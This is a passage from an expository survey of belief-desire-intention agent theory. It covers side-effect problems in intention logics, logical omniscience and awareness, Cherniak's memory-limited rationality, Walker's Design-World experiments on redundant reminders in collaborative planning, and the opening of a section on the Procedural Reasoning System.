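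This test works only if the patient could stop believing that fillings hurt. If he will always believe it, the pain remains a goal for as long as the filling does, and can also count as persistent. This is a serious limitation for an agent whose rules about effects never change, because the test may fail for the effects the agent is most sure of. For example, an agent with a fixed delete list will always believe that placing a rug makes that rug unavailable.

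Rao and Georgeff's logic avoids this difficulty. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), an agent forms its goals and intentions partly by removing branches from its belief worlds, as Phil did before his election. Removing branches wouldn't be enough for the patient, because every branch with a filling also has pain. But the logic also allows goal and intention worlds that don't correspond to any of his belief worlds, including one where he has the filling without pain.

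The patient intends only what holds in all his intention worlds, so he intends the filling and not the pain. This is true even if he will always believe that fillings hurt. Despite the extra worlds, he can't aim for something he believes is impossible, because each belief world must still have a trimmed version among his goal worlds.

In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff conclude that Cohen and Levesque's logic solves only some of the side-effect problems and that their own solves them all. They acknowledge, however, that their logic captures only a weak form of Bratman's *asymmetry thesis*. This thesis holds that it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one won't do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that one will.

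Their solution also covers only side effects that the agent *believes* will follow. The agent still intends every logical consequence of what it intends, because a logical consequence holds in every possible world, including the extra ones. If a designer defined "placing the rug" to include no longer having it available, an agent that intended to place its rug would also intend to be without it. The designer can avoid this by representing the loss as an effect that the agent believes its action will have. The agent can then count the loss against the option when it deliberates, and still accept another green rug if someone offers one.

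## Accessible premises: the difference between storing a fact and being able to use it

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent intends every logical consequence of what it intends. Logics of this kind usually treat belief the same way, so an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. This assumption hides a common failure of practical reasoning, in which an agent has stored every fact it needs but decides badly because it couldn't use one of them at the time.

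### Agents that know too much

Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, state the assumption as an axiom about knowledge:

(K*P* ∧ K(*P* → *Q*)) → K*Q*

Here K means "the agent knows that". If she knows P, and knows that P implies Q, then she knows Q. The axiom follows from defining knowledge as truth in every world the agent considers possible. If P and "if P then Q" are both true in all those worlds, then so is Q. By the same definition she knows every logical truth, however complicated. Philosophers and computer scientists call this *logical omniscience*. It is a problem in computer security, for example, when people reason about an attacker who can't factor a large number. A logically omniscient attacker would know the factors as soon as he knew the number.

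The difference between storing a fact and being able to use it also causes trouble for practical reasoning. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, describes a man called Smith who wants to know whether a gasoline tank is empty and looks inside by the light of a match. Smith believes that a flame can ignite gasoline and that his match has a flame, and he isn't suicidal.

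It is simpler to accept that Smith had both beliefs all along and didn't put them together than to say he lacked one when he looked into the tank. If people believed everything their beliefs implied, he must have lacked one, or he would have known he was in danger. But he lights bonfires with matches and wouldn't touch the tip of a burning one. Cherniak objects that we would have to describe Smith as losing a belief at the tank and getting it back at the next bonfire. Anyone at all forgetful would be changing his mind constantly.

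### Explicit belief and awareness

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) distinguishes explicit beliefs, which an agent actually has, from implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from them. Smith implicitly believes that his match could ignite the gasoline, but doesn't explicitly believe it. The distinction describes his mistake but doesn't explain why he missed this conclusion and not some other one.

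Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern developed the distinction further in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985). In one of their logics, each agent has a set of sentences that it is aware of. The agent explicitly knows Q if Q is in that set and is true in every world the agent considers possible. Schipper's *Awareness* (2014) describes explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge plus awareness.

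Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, finds four senses of "awareness" in Fagin and Halpern's work: being able to entertain a possibility at all, consciously attending to it, having considered it in one's reasoning, and being able to derive it within a given time. Smith can entertain the thought that a match might ignite gasoline, but he isn't attending to it.

Many later writers had the ability to entertain a thought in mind, and they often assume that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of all the basic facts that the sentence mentions. With that assumption, the logic can't describe Smith's mistake. Let P be what he knows about the match and Q the danger:

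1. Smith explicitly knows P and "if P then Q", so he is aware of both.
2. "If P then Q" mentions every fact that Q mentions, so he is aware of Q.
3. P and "if P then Q" are true in every world he considers possible, so Q is too.
4. He therefore explicitly knows Q.

Schipper raises the same worry when he asks whether unawareness isn't sometimes a failure to "connect various thoughts".

Without the assumption, a modeller can put any sentences in the awareness set, including P and "if P then Q" but not Q. Halpern and Pucella compare this approach with three others: listing the sentences an agent knows, giving it an algorithm that computes what it knows, and letting it consider logically impossible worlds. All four can represent an agent that knows any finite list of sentences, provided the model allows the agent to consider no world possible. So these logics can represent any pattern of forgetfulness,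 but a modeller who wants to predict what an agent will overlook has to get the pattern from another source.

Another of Fagin and Halpern's logics comes closer to describing Smith's case. It treats an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs, so the agent can miss a conclusion that needs beliefs from two clusters. Cherniak uses a theory of memory to explain what determines the clusters.

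### Memory and rationality

Cherniak's account relies on psychologists' distinction between short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory holds about six items, each for less than half a minute unless the person repeats it. Long-term memory has no practical limit, but beliefs there are almost inert. A belief can serve as a premise or influence an action only after the person has recalled it to short-term memory. When people need something from long-term memory, they search only part of it, which they can do because they organise it by subject.

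Smith had decided he needed more light, so he searched his beliefs about means of illumination, where he had filed the match. He had filed his belief that flames ignite gasoline with his beliefs about means of ignition, so he didn't find it there. Scientists make the same kind of mistake. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that molds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means bacteria aren't growing there. They didn't consider that molds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory contamination and the second under theory.

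One could accept all this as psychology and deny that it has anything to do with rationality. Cherniak argues that the two can't be kept apart, for roughly these reasons:

- Beliefs in long-term memory don't interact, so inconsistencies build up there and useful conclusions go undrawn. People can correct this only while the beliefs are active. We therefore expect more of active beliefs. Someone may have proved that *a* = *b* and, much earlier, that *b* = *c*, and still wonder whether *a* = *c*. If he claimed to have both results in mind and still couldn't see it, we would doubt that he did.
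- A creature that recalled its beliefs at random would hardly ever act on the relevant ones, and we would have no reason to say that it had beliefs at all. Fairly efficient recall is therefore part of being an agent.
- Recall can't be efficient if it involves searching everything, so the agent has to divide its memory into parts and will sometimes search the wrong one. If the parts are large, searching them is slow. If they are small, the agent misses more.

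On this argument, mistakes like Smith's are a cost of organising memory sensibly. Checking everything isn't a realistic alternative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* repeats Cherniak's calculation that a complete consistency check of 140 independent beliefs would involve about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls these cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The larger number is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways in which 140 sentences can be true or false.)

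Defenders of ideal standards reply that a theory of rationality can begin with agents that have no memory limits, just as physicists begin with models that have no friction. People would then be more or less rational depending on how close they came to these agents. The philosopher Anthony Appiah worried that Cherniak's own standard was too weak, since it requires only that an agent remove *some* of its inconsistencies. Someone who removed a few at arbitrary times would satisfy it. Cherniak can require more consistency among beliefs that are easy to recall, but people's memories differ, so he would need to say whose memory sets the standard.

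These objections concern what counts as fully rational and don't help to predict what Smith will do at the tank. To predict that, even a defender of ideal standards needs to know which beliefs Smith can access. The designer of an artificial agent needs to know the same about the agent, and has the advantage of having built its memory.

### Walker's rule

Walker turned the idea into a rule of inference for agents in conversation. She calls a proposition "salient" if a resource-limited agent can reach it at that moment. With "accessible" in place of her word, the rule is:

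accessible(*P*) ∧ believes(*P*) ∧ accessible(*P* → *Q*) ∧ believes(*P* → *Q*) → believes(*Q*)

An agent infers Q from P and "if P then Q" only when it believes both premises and can access both. If a partner wrongly says that a lamp is worth 90 points, the agent can access the claim but won't reason from it unless it believes it. The agent also can't reason from its own belief that its rug is worth 56 points if it can't access that belief. An agent that could access everything it had stored would draw conclusions as the standard axiom describes.

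Walker's rule restricts the premises, whereas Fagin and Halpern's awareness set restricts the conclusion. Her rule is better at predicting mistakes, because a modeller who knows which premises an agent can access can work out which conclusions it will miss, without listing them by hand. Accessibility is closest to attention among Elliott's four senses, though it needn't be conscious. Cherniak mentions, for example, that people drive properly while thinking about a conversation.

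The rule covers only failures of recall. Once both premises are accessible, the agent always draws the conclusion, however little time it has. Walker acknowledges that real agents may run out of time even when they know all the relevant rules.

A companion rule makes P accessible to the hearer when one agent says P to another. Telling someone something they already believe can therefore change what they go on to infer.

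### What goes wrong when each premise is missing

Each of the three steps in furnishing the house depends on a different fact, so each fails in its own way.

| Step | Premise out of reach | What the agent does | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means-end reasoning | The agent has the green rug | Doesn't consider the rug | Workable, but may be worth less |
| Deliberation | The green rug is worth 56 points | Can't compare the rug properly with other options | Workable, but may be worth less |
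| Act-effect inference | The agents intend to put the rug in the study | Goes on treating the rug as available | May contain a step that nobody can carry out |

Suppose the agent has the rug and a lamp worth 30 points, and the study has one place left. If the agent can't recall that it has the rug, the lamp is its only option, and it scores 26 points less than it would with the rug. If it remembers having the rug but not what the rug is worth, it has two options and no good way to choose between them, so it may pick the lamp and lose the same 26 points.

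The two mistakes look the same from outside but need different remedies. Walker's agents both know the value of every piece of furniture, so a partner can point out that the rug is worth 56 points. This helps an agent that was already considering the rug, but it doesn't restore an agent's belief that it has the rug. The partner may be unable to supply that belief, because each agent starts out knowing only which pieces it has itself.

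The failure of act-effect inference is more serious because it leaves a false belief in place, as it did for the agent that planned to put one rug in two rooms. An agent can make this mistake even after drawing the right conclusion, if it later can't retrieve it. Walker says she commonly believes there are eggs in her refrigerator although she used them in a quiche the evening before. When she cooked the eggs, she presumably knew they were gone, but by the next day she could recall having them and not using them up.

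She planned a meal around the eggs only because she remembered having them and forgot using them. If she had also forgotten having them, she wouldn't have planned that meal. An agent that recalls more of its old beliefs is therefore not always better off, since it may recall that it had something but not that it has used it.

Walker (1994), in *Experimentally Evaluating Communicative Strategies*, divides planning mistakes into two kinds: missing a belief that would have led to the best plan, and missing a belief about how the world has changed as a result of planning. The first kind includes failures in means-end reasoning and failures in deliberation. Distinguishing these two failures is useful because a reminder that repairs one may not repair the other, as the rug and the lamp show.

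### Counting premises

Walker measures the difficulty of an inference by the number of independent premises that must be accessible at the same time. Each of the three steps needs one. To make the task harder, she had the agents look for matched pairs, which are two pieces of furniture of the same colour. If the green rug is in the study and the green lamp is in the living room, an agent needs four premises to infer that they match across the two rooms:

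- The agents intend to put the rug in the study.
- The agents intend to put the lamp in the living room.
- The rug and the lamp are the same colour.
- The study and the living room are different rooms.

In another version of the task, the two pieces must be in the same room, so the last premise changes. An agent that also wants to work out the pair's total value needs the value of each piece, which makes six premises in all.

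The more premises an inference needs, the less often an agent can make it. Suppose an agent can reach any given premise 80% of the time, and reaching one has no effect on reaching another. It can then make an inference from one premise 80% of the time, from four premises 41%, and from six 26%. If two agents both have to make the four-premise inference, they both succeed only 17% of the time.

Facts an agent learned together are often accessible together, so real premises aren't independent in this way. Walker expects pairs in the same room to be easier than pairs in different rooms, although both need four premises. Her agents finish one room before starting the next, so an intention about the same room is likely to be more recent. The number of premises therefore predicts difficulty only when the premises are about equally easy to recall.

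The number of premises also depends on how a designer writes the facts down. "The rug and the lamp are the same colour" is one premise, but an agent that had stored "the rug is green" and "the lamp is green" separately would need two. General rules, such as "two pieces of the same colour make a pair", still don't count toward this number, even though Walker's rule of inference requires them to be accessible too.

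Difficulty in this sense differs from the length of an argument. A chain of ten inferences that each need one new fact may be easier than a single inference that needs four facts at once, as long as the agent can retain each result until the next step.

### Evidence from radio advice

If people can reason only from facts they can call to mind, it should sometimes help to tell them what they already know. Walker gives the example of two people walking to work. One says, "Let's walk along Walnut Street. It's shorter." The other already knows this, but now has a reason to agree without having to search for one.

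Many theories of conversation imply that speakers should leave out redundant information. To see whether they do, Walker analysed 55 dialogues from five hours of a live radio show on which callers asked for financial advice. She counted an utterance as redundant if something already said in the dialogue entailed, presupposed or implied it. By that definition, a conclusion can be redundant even if nobody has stated it, because a logically omniscient listener would already have drawn it. About 12% of the utterances were redundant.

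In one dialogue the host advises a caller to spread her money around, since all her certificates run for six months. They then talk about retirement investments for 14 utterances. When he returns to the certificates, he repeats the advice and the fact that they all run for six months, though the caller had already accepted both. He adds that he doesn't like putting all his eggs in one basket. Walker's explanation is that the host thought the repeated points were no longer accessible to her, and that she needed them to see why she should follow his advice.

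Other redundant utterances have different uses. A caller who hears that she can move her money "without penalty" and repeats "without penalty" shows that she has understood and accepted the answer. The 12% figure includes repetitions like this, so it doesn't measure how often people compensate for limited memory. Redundant utterances weren't associated with long pauses or other signs of hesitation, which counts against another explanation Walker considered, that people repeat things because they can't think of anything else to say.

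For a more direct test, Walker compared stated inferences with paraphrases. An inference combines two or more earlier statements, as when the host tells a caller with a company pension, "then you're not eligible". A paraphrase rewords a single earlier statement. Walker calls these earlier statements antecedents and counted them as accessible if they came within the last two turns.

| | Stated inferences | Paraphrases |
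|---|---|---|
| Antecedents accessible | 24 | 43 |
| Antecedents not accessible | 8 | 39 |
| **Share accessible** | **75%** | **52%** |

People mostly stated inferences soon after the premises, but they paraphrased old statements nearly as often as recent ones. Walker's rule predicts this difference, because drawing a conclusion requires accessible premises, while a paraphrase can make an old statement accessible again.

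The difference is only just statistically significant at the 5% level (χ² = 4.835), and would not have been if Walker had classified one of the 24 inferences as having inaccessible antecedents. The test assumes that the utterances are independent, which is doubtful when so many come from the same host. The totals also depend on how one classifies an inference with one recent antecedent and one old one.

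Walker admits that turns are a rough substitute for memory. A listener may have forgotten something from the last turn or still be thinking about something from ten turns ago. The eight inferences with older antecedents therefore don't refute the rule, since the speaker may have recalled the premises silently. But the possibility of silent recall also makes the rule hard to refute with a transcript, which records only the inferences people said aloud. People might often draw conclusions from old premises without mentioning them. They might also state conclusions promptly simply because conclusions are most relevant while the topic is still under discussion.

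Walker says corpus analysis can only weakly support hypotheses about how agents process information. To test whether inaccessible premises cause bad decisions, she needed agents whose access to their beliefs she could vary without changing the beliefs.

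## The Design-World experiments: what happens when premises are out of reach

Walker's Design-World simulated two agents furnishing a house and let her control which premises they could reach. She could give two pairs of agents the same beliefs and let one pair search more of its memory than the other. She could also have agents repeat facts they both already knew, which put a chosen premise back within reach. Her fullest account of the results is *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue* (1996).

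### Two agents furnish a house

The study and the living room each have space for four pieces of furniture. On its turn, an agent in Walker and Jordan's *Design-World* processes its partner's message, looks for pieces it could place, compares them and replies.

In one dialogue, Bill proposes the green rug for the study. Kim answers by proposing the green lamp, and because she hasn't objected to the rug, both agents now intend to put the rug in the study. Bill then proposes the green couch, but Kim prefers a purple one and proposes that instead. Bill tells her that the green couch is worth 56 points, a fact she has had in memory from the start, and says it is the better choice. One house that agents agreed on this way was worth 434 points.

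The agents use a version of IRMA with a simpler filter that has no override. The main addition is a working memory that determines which of the agent's stored beliefs are accessible to its reasoning.

### How the agents remember

Walker adapted the agents' working memory from Thomas Landauer's 1975 model. Each agent's memory is a cube with 16 locations along each side, or 4,096 in all, and a pointer marks the agent's current place in it. The agent stores each new fact near the last one, in a random direction, and moves the pointer there. It never erases anything, and if it meets the same fact three times, it stores three copies.

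To recall something, the agent searches outwards from the pointer, up to a fixed number of steps called its search radius. Everything within this radius is accessible. A search that passes one side of the cube continues from the opposite side.

Walker compared three memory settings, each covering two radii. The last column counts the locations within each radius.

| Memory setting | Search radius | Locations within reach |
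|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 or 4 | 63 or 129 |
| Middle | 6 or 7 | 377 or 575 |
| High | 11 or 16 | 1,858 or 3,521 |

Walker and Rambow's *The Role of Cognitive Modeling in Achieving Communicative Intentions* reports that an agent with a radius of 1 reaches seven locations and remembers only the last few things it learned. Most locations are empty, so an agent can recall far fewer facts than the number of locations it reaches.

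Like people, an agent in this model is more likely to recall recent facts, which tend to be near the pointer, and repeated facts, which have copies in several places. With a radius of 7, the model also matched people's performance at remembering whether a word had been on a list. Nobody had measured how well people remember furniture while planning a house, so Walker assumed that people would fall somewhere in the middle of her range.

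Because the pointer moves, hearing one fact can also put another out of reach. Suppose Kim has a search radius of 3, and her belief that she has a lamp is three steps from the pointer. Bill mentions that the rug is worth 56 points. Kim stores this, and the pointer moves one step away from her belief about the lamp. The belief is still in memory, but it is now four steps away, so she can't consider the lamp. Walker describes this as one fact *displacing* another from working memory.

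### Four tasks and four ways of talking

Walker made the agents' job harder by changing how she scored the finished house.

| Task | How the plan scores | Walker's name |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The agents get the value of each piece they can actually place | Standard |
| Shared reasons | The plan scores nothing unless both agents have the same reason for every choice | Zero-Nonmatching-Beliefs |
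| Matched pairs | Only pieces in pairs of one colour count, and each pair earns 50 extra points if both agents notice it | Matched-Pair |
| No errors | One step that the agents can't carry out makes the whole plan worthless | Zero-Invalids |

The matched-pairs task has two versions, one with both pieces in the same room and one with the pieces in different rooms.

These rules represent differences between real tasks. A union and an employer can agree on a shorter working week for different reasons, the union because its members can earn more overtime and the employer because its insurance will cost less. The agreement works, but either side may abandon it when its reason disappears. A plan that requires shared reasons should therefore be more stable. The no-errors task is like building a tower, where nothing can stand on a missing foundation block. Mistakes normally matter less when furnishing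 a room, because a room without a chair is still usable.

The agents also had four ways of talking. In the simplest, which Walker calls All-Implicit, an agent makes its proposal and adds nothing. The other three repeat something that the partner already knows or could infer:

- An agent can state the value of a piece before proposing it. This supplies the premise for deliberation. (Explicit-Warrant)
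- After an agreement, an agent can say that they have agreed on the green rug and no longer have it. This supplies both the premise and the conclusion of the act-effect inference. (Close-Consequence)
- Before proposing a purple rug, an agent can mention that they have already agreed on a purple couch. This supplies one of the four premises needed to notice a matched pair. (Matched-Pair-Inference-Explicit)

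None of these supplies the premise that means-end reasoning needs, that an agent has a particular piece of furniture. Walker tested supplying it separately by having agents list all their options before they started a room. Listing didn't help when both agents had the same memory limits, because the list displaced other useful facts from memory. In pilot studies, it could help when only one agent had limited memory, since that agent could tell its partner about its furniture before forgetting it.

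### What talking and remembering cost

Repeating facts makes a conversation longer but can save the listener the effort of searching for them. To compare these costs, Walker subtracted both agents' effort from the value of their plan:

performance = value of plan − (*m* × messages + *i* × inferences + *r* × retrievals)

Here *m*, *i* and *r* are the penalties for one message, one inference and one retrieval. She tried setting all three to zero, making retrieval the main source of penalties (*m* = 1, *i* = 1, *r* = 0.01), and penalising only messages (*m* = 10, *i* = *r* = 0).

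Walker and Rambow count retrievals by the number of locations an agent searches, so with a penalty of 0.01 points per retrieval, searching every location within a radius of 16 would deduct about 35 points, more than many pieces of furniture are worth. They distinguish an agent's ability to reach a fact, which depends on the radius, from the effort of reaching it, which depends on the penalty. An agent that can recall everything may still do better if its partner saves it the search.

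Messages can lower the score just as much. An agreed plan for eight pieces needs at least eight proposals, so stating the value with each proposal adds at least eight messages and, at 10 points per message, deducts at least 80 points.

### How to read the statistics

The pointer moves at random, so two runs with identical settings can end differently. Walker therefore simulated 200 dialogues for each strategy at each memory setting, or 1,200 dialogues for every comparison of two strategies.

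The numbers in brackets below are test statistics, which are larger when two strategies' average scores differ more relative to the variation between dialogues. A statistic of 3.88 is significant at the 5% level and one of 6.66 at the 1% level.

These statistics depend on the number of dialogues as well as the size of the difference, so they aren't effect sizes. If two strategies really differ, running 400 dialogues instead of 200 will roughly double the statistic without making either strategy more useful. With 200 dialogues, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to reach 3.88. A statistic of 260 is therefore much stronger evidence of a difference than one of 4, but it doesn't mean a strategy earned 65 times as many extra points.

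### Restating a value

Walker expected agents with little memory to benefit most from hearing values again, because they could then compare options instead of guessing. The table compares agents who stated values with agents who added nothing.

| Task | Main expense | Low memory | Middle memory | High memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | No clear difference (0.29) | No clear difference (2.79) | No clear difference (0.39) |
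| Standard | Retrieval | No clear difference (0.27) | Helps (86.43) | No clear difference (2.07) |
| Standard | Messages | Hurts (7.69) | No clear difference (0.12) | Hurts (39.65) |
| Shared reasons | None | Helps (260.6) | Helps (195.5) | Helps (4.48) |
| Shared reasons | Messages | Helps (246.4) | Helps (242.7) | Hurts (7.56) |

On the standard task, low-memory agents gained nothing from the reminder, even when communication carried no penalty. Walker explains that the reminder helped them deliberate but pushed facts about their furniture out of memory, so they found fewer options. Finding an option matters more to these agents than choosing the best one. An agent that chooses a 30-point lamp over a 56-point rug loses 26 points, while one that leaves the place empty loses all 56.

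This explanation fits the result, but so does the simpler explanation that hearing values made little difference to these agents either way. The experiments on restating effects provide better evidence for displacement.

Restating values did help middle-memory agents when retrieval was heavily penalized. It hadn't significantly improved their score when nothing was penalized, so the benefit probably came from having less to search for. When messages were heavily penalized, restating values hurt low- and high-memory agents. It is unclear why middle-memory agents weren't hurt too, but stating values may have prevented some rejections, which are also messages.

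Walker also gives a statistic of 1,136 for the interaction between memory and strategy in the first row, which would mean that the strategy's effect depended heavily on how much memory the agents had. But a strong interaction requires a clear effect at some memory setting, and the three numbers in that row are small. If she calculated the statistic in the usual way, it is incompatible with those numbers, so the separate comparisons are a safer guide.

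Restating values helped a great deal when both agents had to share reasons. An agent with only one option may accept it without recalling its value. This is harmless on the standard task, but on the shared-reasons task it makes the whole plan worthless, because the agents have agreed on a piece without agreeing on why. Even if the agents had a 90% chance of sharing the reason for each piece, they would share all eight reasons only 43% of the time.

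An agent that states the value with every proposal ensures that its partner can reach it. This helped low- and middle-memory agents even with a 10-point penalty per message. High-memory agents could usually find the value themselves, so they benefited only when messages carried no penalty.

### Restating an effect

The agents always make the act-effect inference when they agree to use the green rug, but they may later fail to recall that the rug is gone and plan to use it again. In some pairs, one agent therefore announced the effect after each agreement. The next table compares these pairs with pairs that made no such announcements, when effort carried no penalty.

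| Task | Low memory | Middle memory | High memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Hurts (8.70) | No clear difference (0.44) | Helps (171.71) |
| No errors | No clear difference (3.64) | Helps (26.62) | Helps (267.72) |

The announcements made low-memory agents do worse on the standard task. Messages carried no penalty here, so the agents must have produced worse plans. This is the clearest evidence for displacement in the 1996 paper. The announcements were true and relevant, but they displaced facts about the furniture that was still available, which left the agents with fewer options.

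High-memory agents gained the most because they could reach nearly everything they had stored, including beliefs that were out of date. When Bill proposes the green rug, Kim stores what the proposal requires, including that Bill has the rug, so she may have several copies of this belief and only one of the later belief that the rug has gone. An agent in Design-World decides what to believe by comparing the related beliefs it finds, so it can settle on an old belief that has many copies. The announcement adds another copy of the new belief.

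Walker hadn't predicted this result, and she says it is unclear whether people's memories work the same way. The result also depends on her decision never to erase anything. An agent that used STRIPS would delete "Bill has the green rug" when it applied the operator, and would have no old copies to rely on by mistake. The experiment therefore shows how a large memory can cause errors, but not that large memories generally do.

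When one error ruined the whole plan, announcing effects helped middle-memory agents as well. Walker reports no difference for low-memory agents on this task, with a statistic of 3.64 that falls just short of significance. But in her later summary of the experiment, she writes that the strategy helped agents at all three memory settings, which the statistic doesn't support.

The lack of a clear benefit may come from two opposing effects. An announcement can stop a low-memory agent from using the rug twice, but it can displace the piece that would have filled the last place. The no-errors task also gives no credit for a plan with fewer than eight pieces.

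### Restating an earlier intention

In the matched-pairs task, an agent has to combine a new proposal with an earlier agreement. Suppose Bill and Kim have put a purple couch in the study, and Bill now proposes a purple rug for the living room. Kim already knows the colours, but if she can't recall the agreement about the couch, she won't notice the pair. Bill can help by mentioning the couch first.

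Walker predicted that this reminder would help more when the two pieces were in different rooms, since the earlier agreement is then likely to be further back in memory, and the results matched this prediction. The reminder helped only low-memory agents when the pieces were in the same room, and that result was only slightly above the test's threshold (4.47). It helped agents with low (21.94), middle (7.71) and high memory (38.85) when the pieces were in different rooms. All three groups still benefited when each message carried a 10-point penalty, although the result for the middle group was close to the threshold (3.94).

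High-memory agents shouldn't have needed help to recall the couch, but Walker explains that they could recall too many possible pairs. Suppose the study contains a purple couch and a purple lamp. When Bill proposes the purple rug, he may be pairing it with the couch while Kim pairs it with the lamp. Both inferences are sensible, but neither pair counts because Bill and Kim haven't inferred the same one. By mentioning the couch, Bill tells Kim which pair he has in mind.

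A reminder can therefore be useful even when the listener could recall the fact without it. Walker suggests that limited memory might be an advantage in human conversation, since people who have only a few recent facts in mind are more likely to draw the same conclusions from them.

### The earlier experiments

In 1994, Walker published results from smaller experiments, with 100 dialogues at each of nine search radii from 1 to 16. She used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two sets of results in the proportion of dialogues scoring below any given number of points. A gap of 0.19, for example, is a difference of 19 percentage points. She counted a strategy as beneficial only if it significantly improved scores at two or more radii.

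In *Experimentally Evaluating Communicative Strategies*, which set penalties of 0.01 per retrieval and 1 per message or inference, announcing effects hurt agents with radii of 1 to 5 on the standard task. This matches the 1996 result for low-memory agents. On the task where one error ruined the plan, the announcements helped agents with radii of 3 to 6. The low-memory setting in 1996 covered radii of 3 and 4, so on this task the earlier experiment supports Walker's summary but not her detailed results. The two experiments used different penalties and tests, and it remains unclear whether low-memory agents benefit from announcements when one error ruins the plan.

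In the 1994 experiments, Walker also tested announcing effects when the agents had to share reasons. The announcements hurt performance, which Walker attributes to their displacing furniture values. A reminder that helps with one step can therefore displace the premise needed for another. The same paper reports that stating values helped less on the no-errors task than on the standard task. This makes sense, because knowing what a rug is worth doesn't stop an agent from using it twice.

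Walker (1994) found in *Discourse and Deliberation* that restating values on the standard task hurt agents with radii of 3 to 5 when retrieval was free, whereas the 1996 experiment found no clear difference at low memory. She again attributes the harm to displacement, but each message also lowered the score by 1 point in the 1994 experiment and had no penalty in the 1996 one. Eight extra messages would lower the score by 8 points, so the penalty may explain part of the harm, though not why it was significant only at those radii.

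The earlier results on shared reasons agree with the later ones. To her "great surprise", Walker found that stating values helped agents with radii of 3 to 11, even at 10 points per message.

### Agents that can't infer enough

An agent might also have every premise in working memory and still fail to draw the conclusion. The 1996 experiments couldn't test this for act-effect inference, because their agents never failed to make that inference.

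Walker reports that in other experiments, stating conclusions helped agents with limited inference do as well as logically omniscient ones. An agent that can't work out that its rug has gone can still believe a partner who tells it so. Repeating premises helps an agent that can't recall them, but an agent that can't draw the inference needs to hear the conclusion.

### When to remind a partner

The agents in the main experiments followed a fixed policy. An agent that stated values did so with every proposal, even if its partner had just heard the value. A better policy would be to remind the partner only when the reminder is likely to save more effort than it takes.

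An agent can't inspect its partner's memory. Walker and Rambow proposed a table, which simulations could fill in, that the speaker would use to judge whether a fact was accessible enough to the listener to leave out. The judgment would depend on the fact's distance in memory and the effort that retrieval and messages require. They also thought it plausible that speakers use their own memory as a model of the listener's.

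Jordan and Walker (1996), in *Deciding to Remind During Collaborative Problem Solving*, tested several ways for an agent to decide whether to remind its partner of something. They hypothesized that an agent should offer a reminder only when doing so reduces the overall effort of solving the problem, and that it can judge this by using its own attentional state as a model of its partner's. Their results supported both hypotheses.

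For example, if Kim has to search her memory for a long time to recall the value of the rug, she can guess that Bill will too, and state the value. If she has just heard it, she can leave it out. This method takes little effort because Kim doesn't have to track everything Bill has heard. It should work best when the two agents have similar memories and have heard the same things recently. If Kim remembers far more than Bill, she will tend to leave out facts that he needs.

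### Does a toy house tell us anything about real tasks?

In a 1993 article with Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen, Steve Hanks objected that simulations of this kind are "experimentation in the small". As Walker quotes him, he argues that experiments are valuable only if they help somebody design a system that solves interesting problems. For Hanks, an experimenter has to show that her results hold beyond the agent and world she studied, that her solution still works when the same problem arises in a larger world, and that the results guide the design of a more realistic agent.

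Walker replies that she varied the task for this reason. Tasks in general differ in how many premises an inference needs, how closely people have to agree and how much damage an error does. She took the agents' design and memory from earlier research instead of inventing them to suit her hypotheses, and she based their ways of talking on real conversations. Similar redundant remarks occur in recordings of people doing other tasks, such as following a route on a map. She also argues that an artificial agent with little time to search its memory is much like one that can search only part of it. She predicts that agents in Phoenix, another simulated world, would benefit from the same strategies.

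This reply makes it reasonable to expect similar problems elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the same strategies would solve them. Walker hadn't tested her prediction about Phoenix. In her own experiments, changing the scoring rule or the penalty for sending a message could make a helpful reminder harmful, so a designer couldn't safely copy a rule such as "always state the value" from Design-World.

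Displacement is more likely to carry over to other systems than any particular score. It requires only that an agent can reach a limited part of its memory and that new information pushes older facts out of reach. Its effect depends on which facts become unreachable and whether the task can tolerate losing them. In Design-World, the furniture changes only through the agents' own agreements. Walker suggests adding or removing pieces during planning, as in Tileworld. This would make the effect of displacement harder to predict, and the agents would have to track changes they hadn't caused as well as the effects of their own decisions.

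## BDI programming systems and the objections to BDI architectures

Walker built her agents to test a theory, but engineers had been using BDI agents for practical tasks since the 1980s. The most influential system was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which researchers at SRI International used to control a robot and diagnose faults on the space shuttle. In 1996, Anand Rao reduced its main ideas to a small programming language, AgentSpeak(L). A program called Jason runs an extended version of that language.

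### Recipes in place of a planner

In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) tested PRS on Flakey, a robot that played an astronaut's assistant on a space station. In one scenario, Flakey is fetching a wrench when it notices a warning light for one of the station's jets. It breaks off, diagnoses the fault and goes back to fetching the wrench. The real robot managed much of this. It planned a route, found its way along hallways and around obstacles, and interrupted its journey when somebody signalled a malfunction from a keyboard.

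PRS gets its options from a plan library. Georgeff and Lansky thought that building every plan out of basic actions would take too long in a changing world, and that an agent often learns how best to reach a goal only while pursuing it. A driver heading for the airport, for example, can't choose a lane before she sees the traffic. The recipes in the library therefore consist mainly of subgoals. Flakey's recipe for reaching a room is to plan a route, leave the current room and follow the route, and it looks for a way to do each step only when it reaches that step. PRS can still search when a recipe calls for it, as Flakey does when it works out a route from its knowledge of the rooms and corridors.

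PRS deliberates by using some of its recipes, rather than a separate component. These recipes are about the agent's own reasoning, such as how to choose when several recipes fit the same goal. Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, call them *metalevel* recipes. If none of them applies, PRS uses a quick fixed procedure. The more often metalevel recipes apply, the more time the agent spends deciding, which makes it cautious rather than bold.

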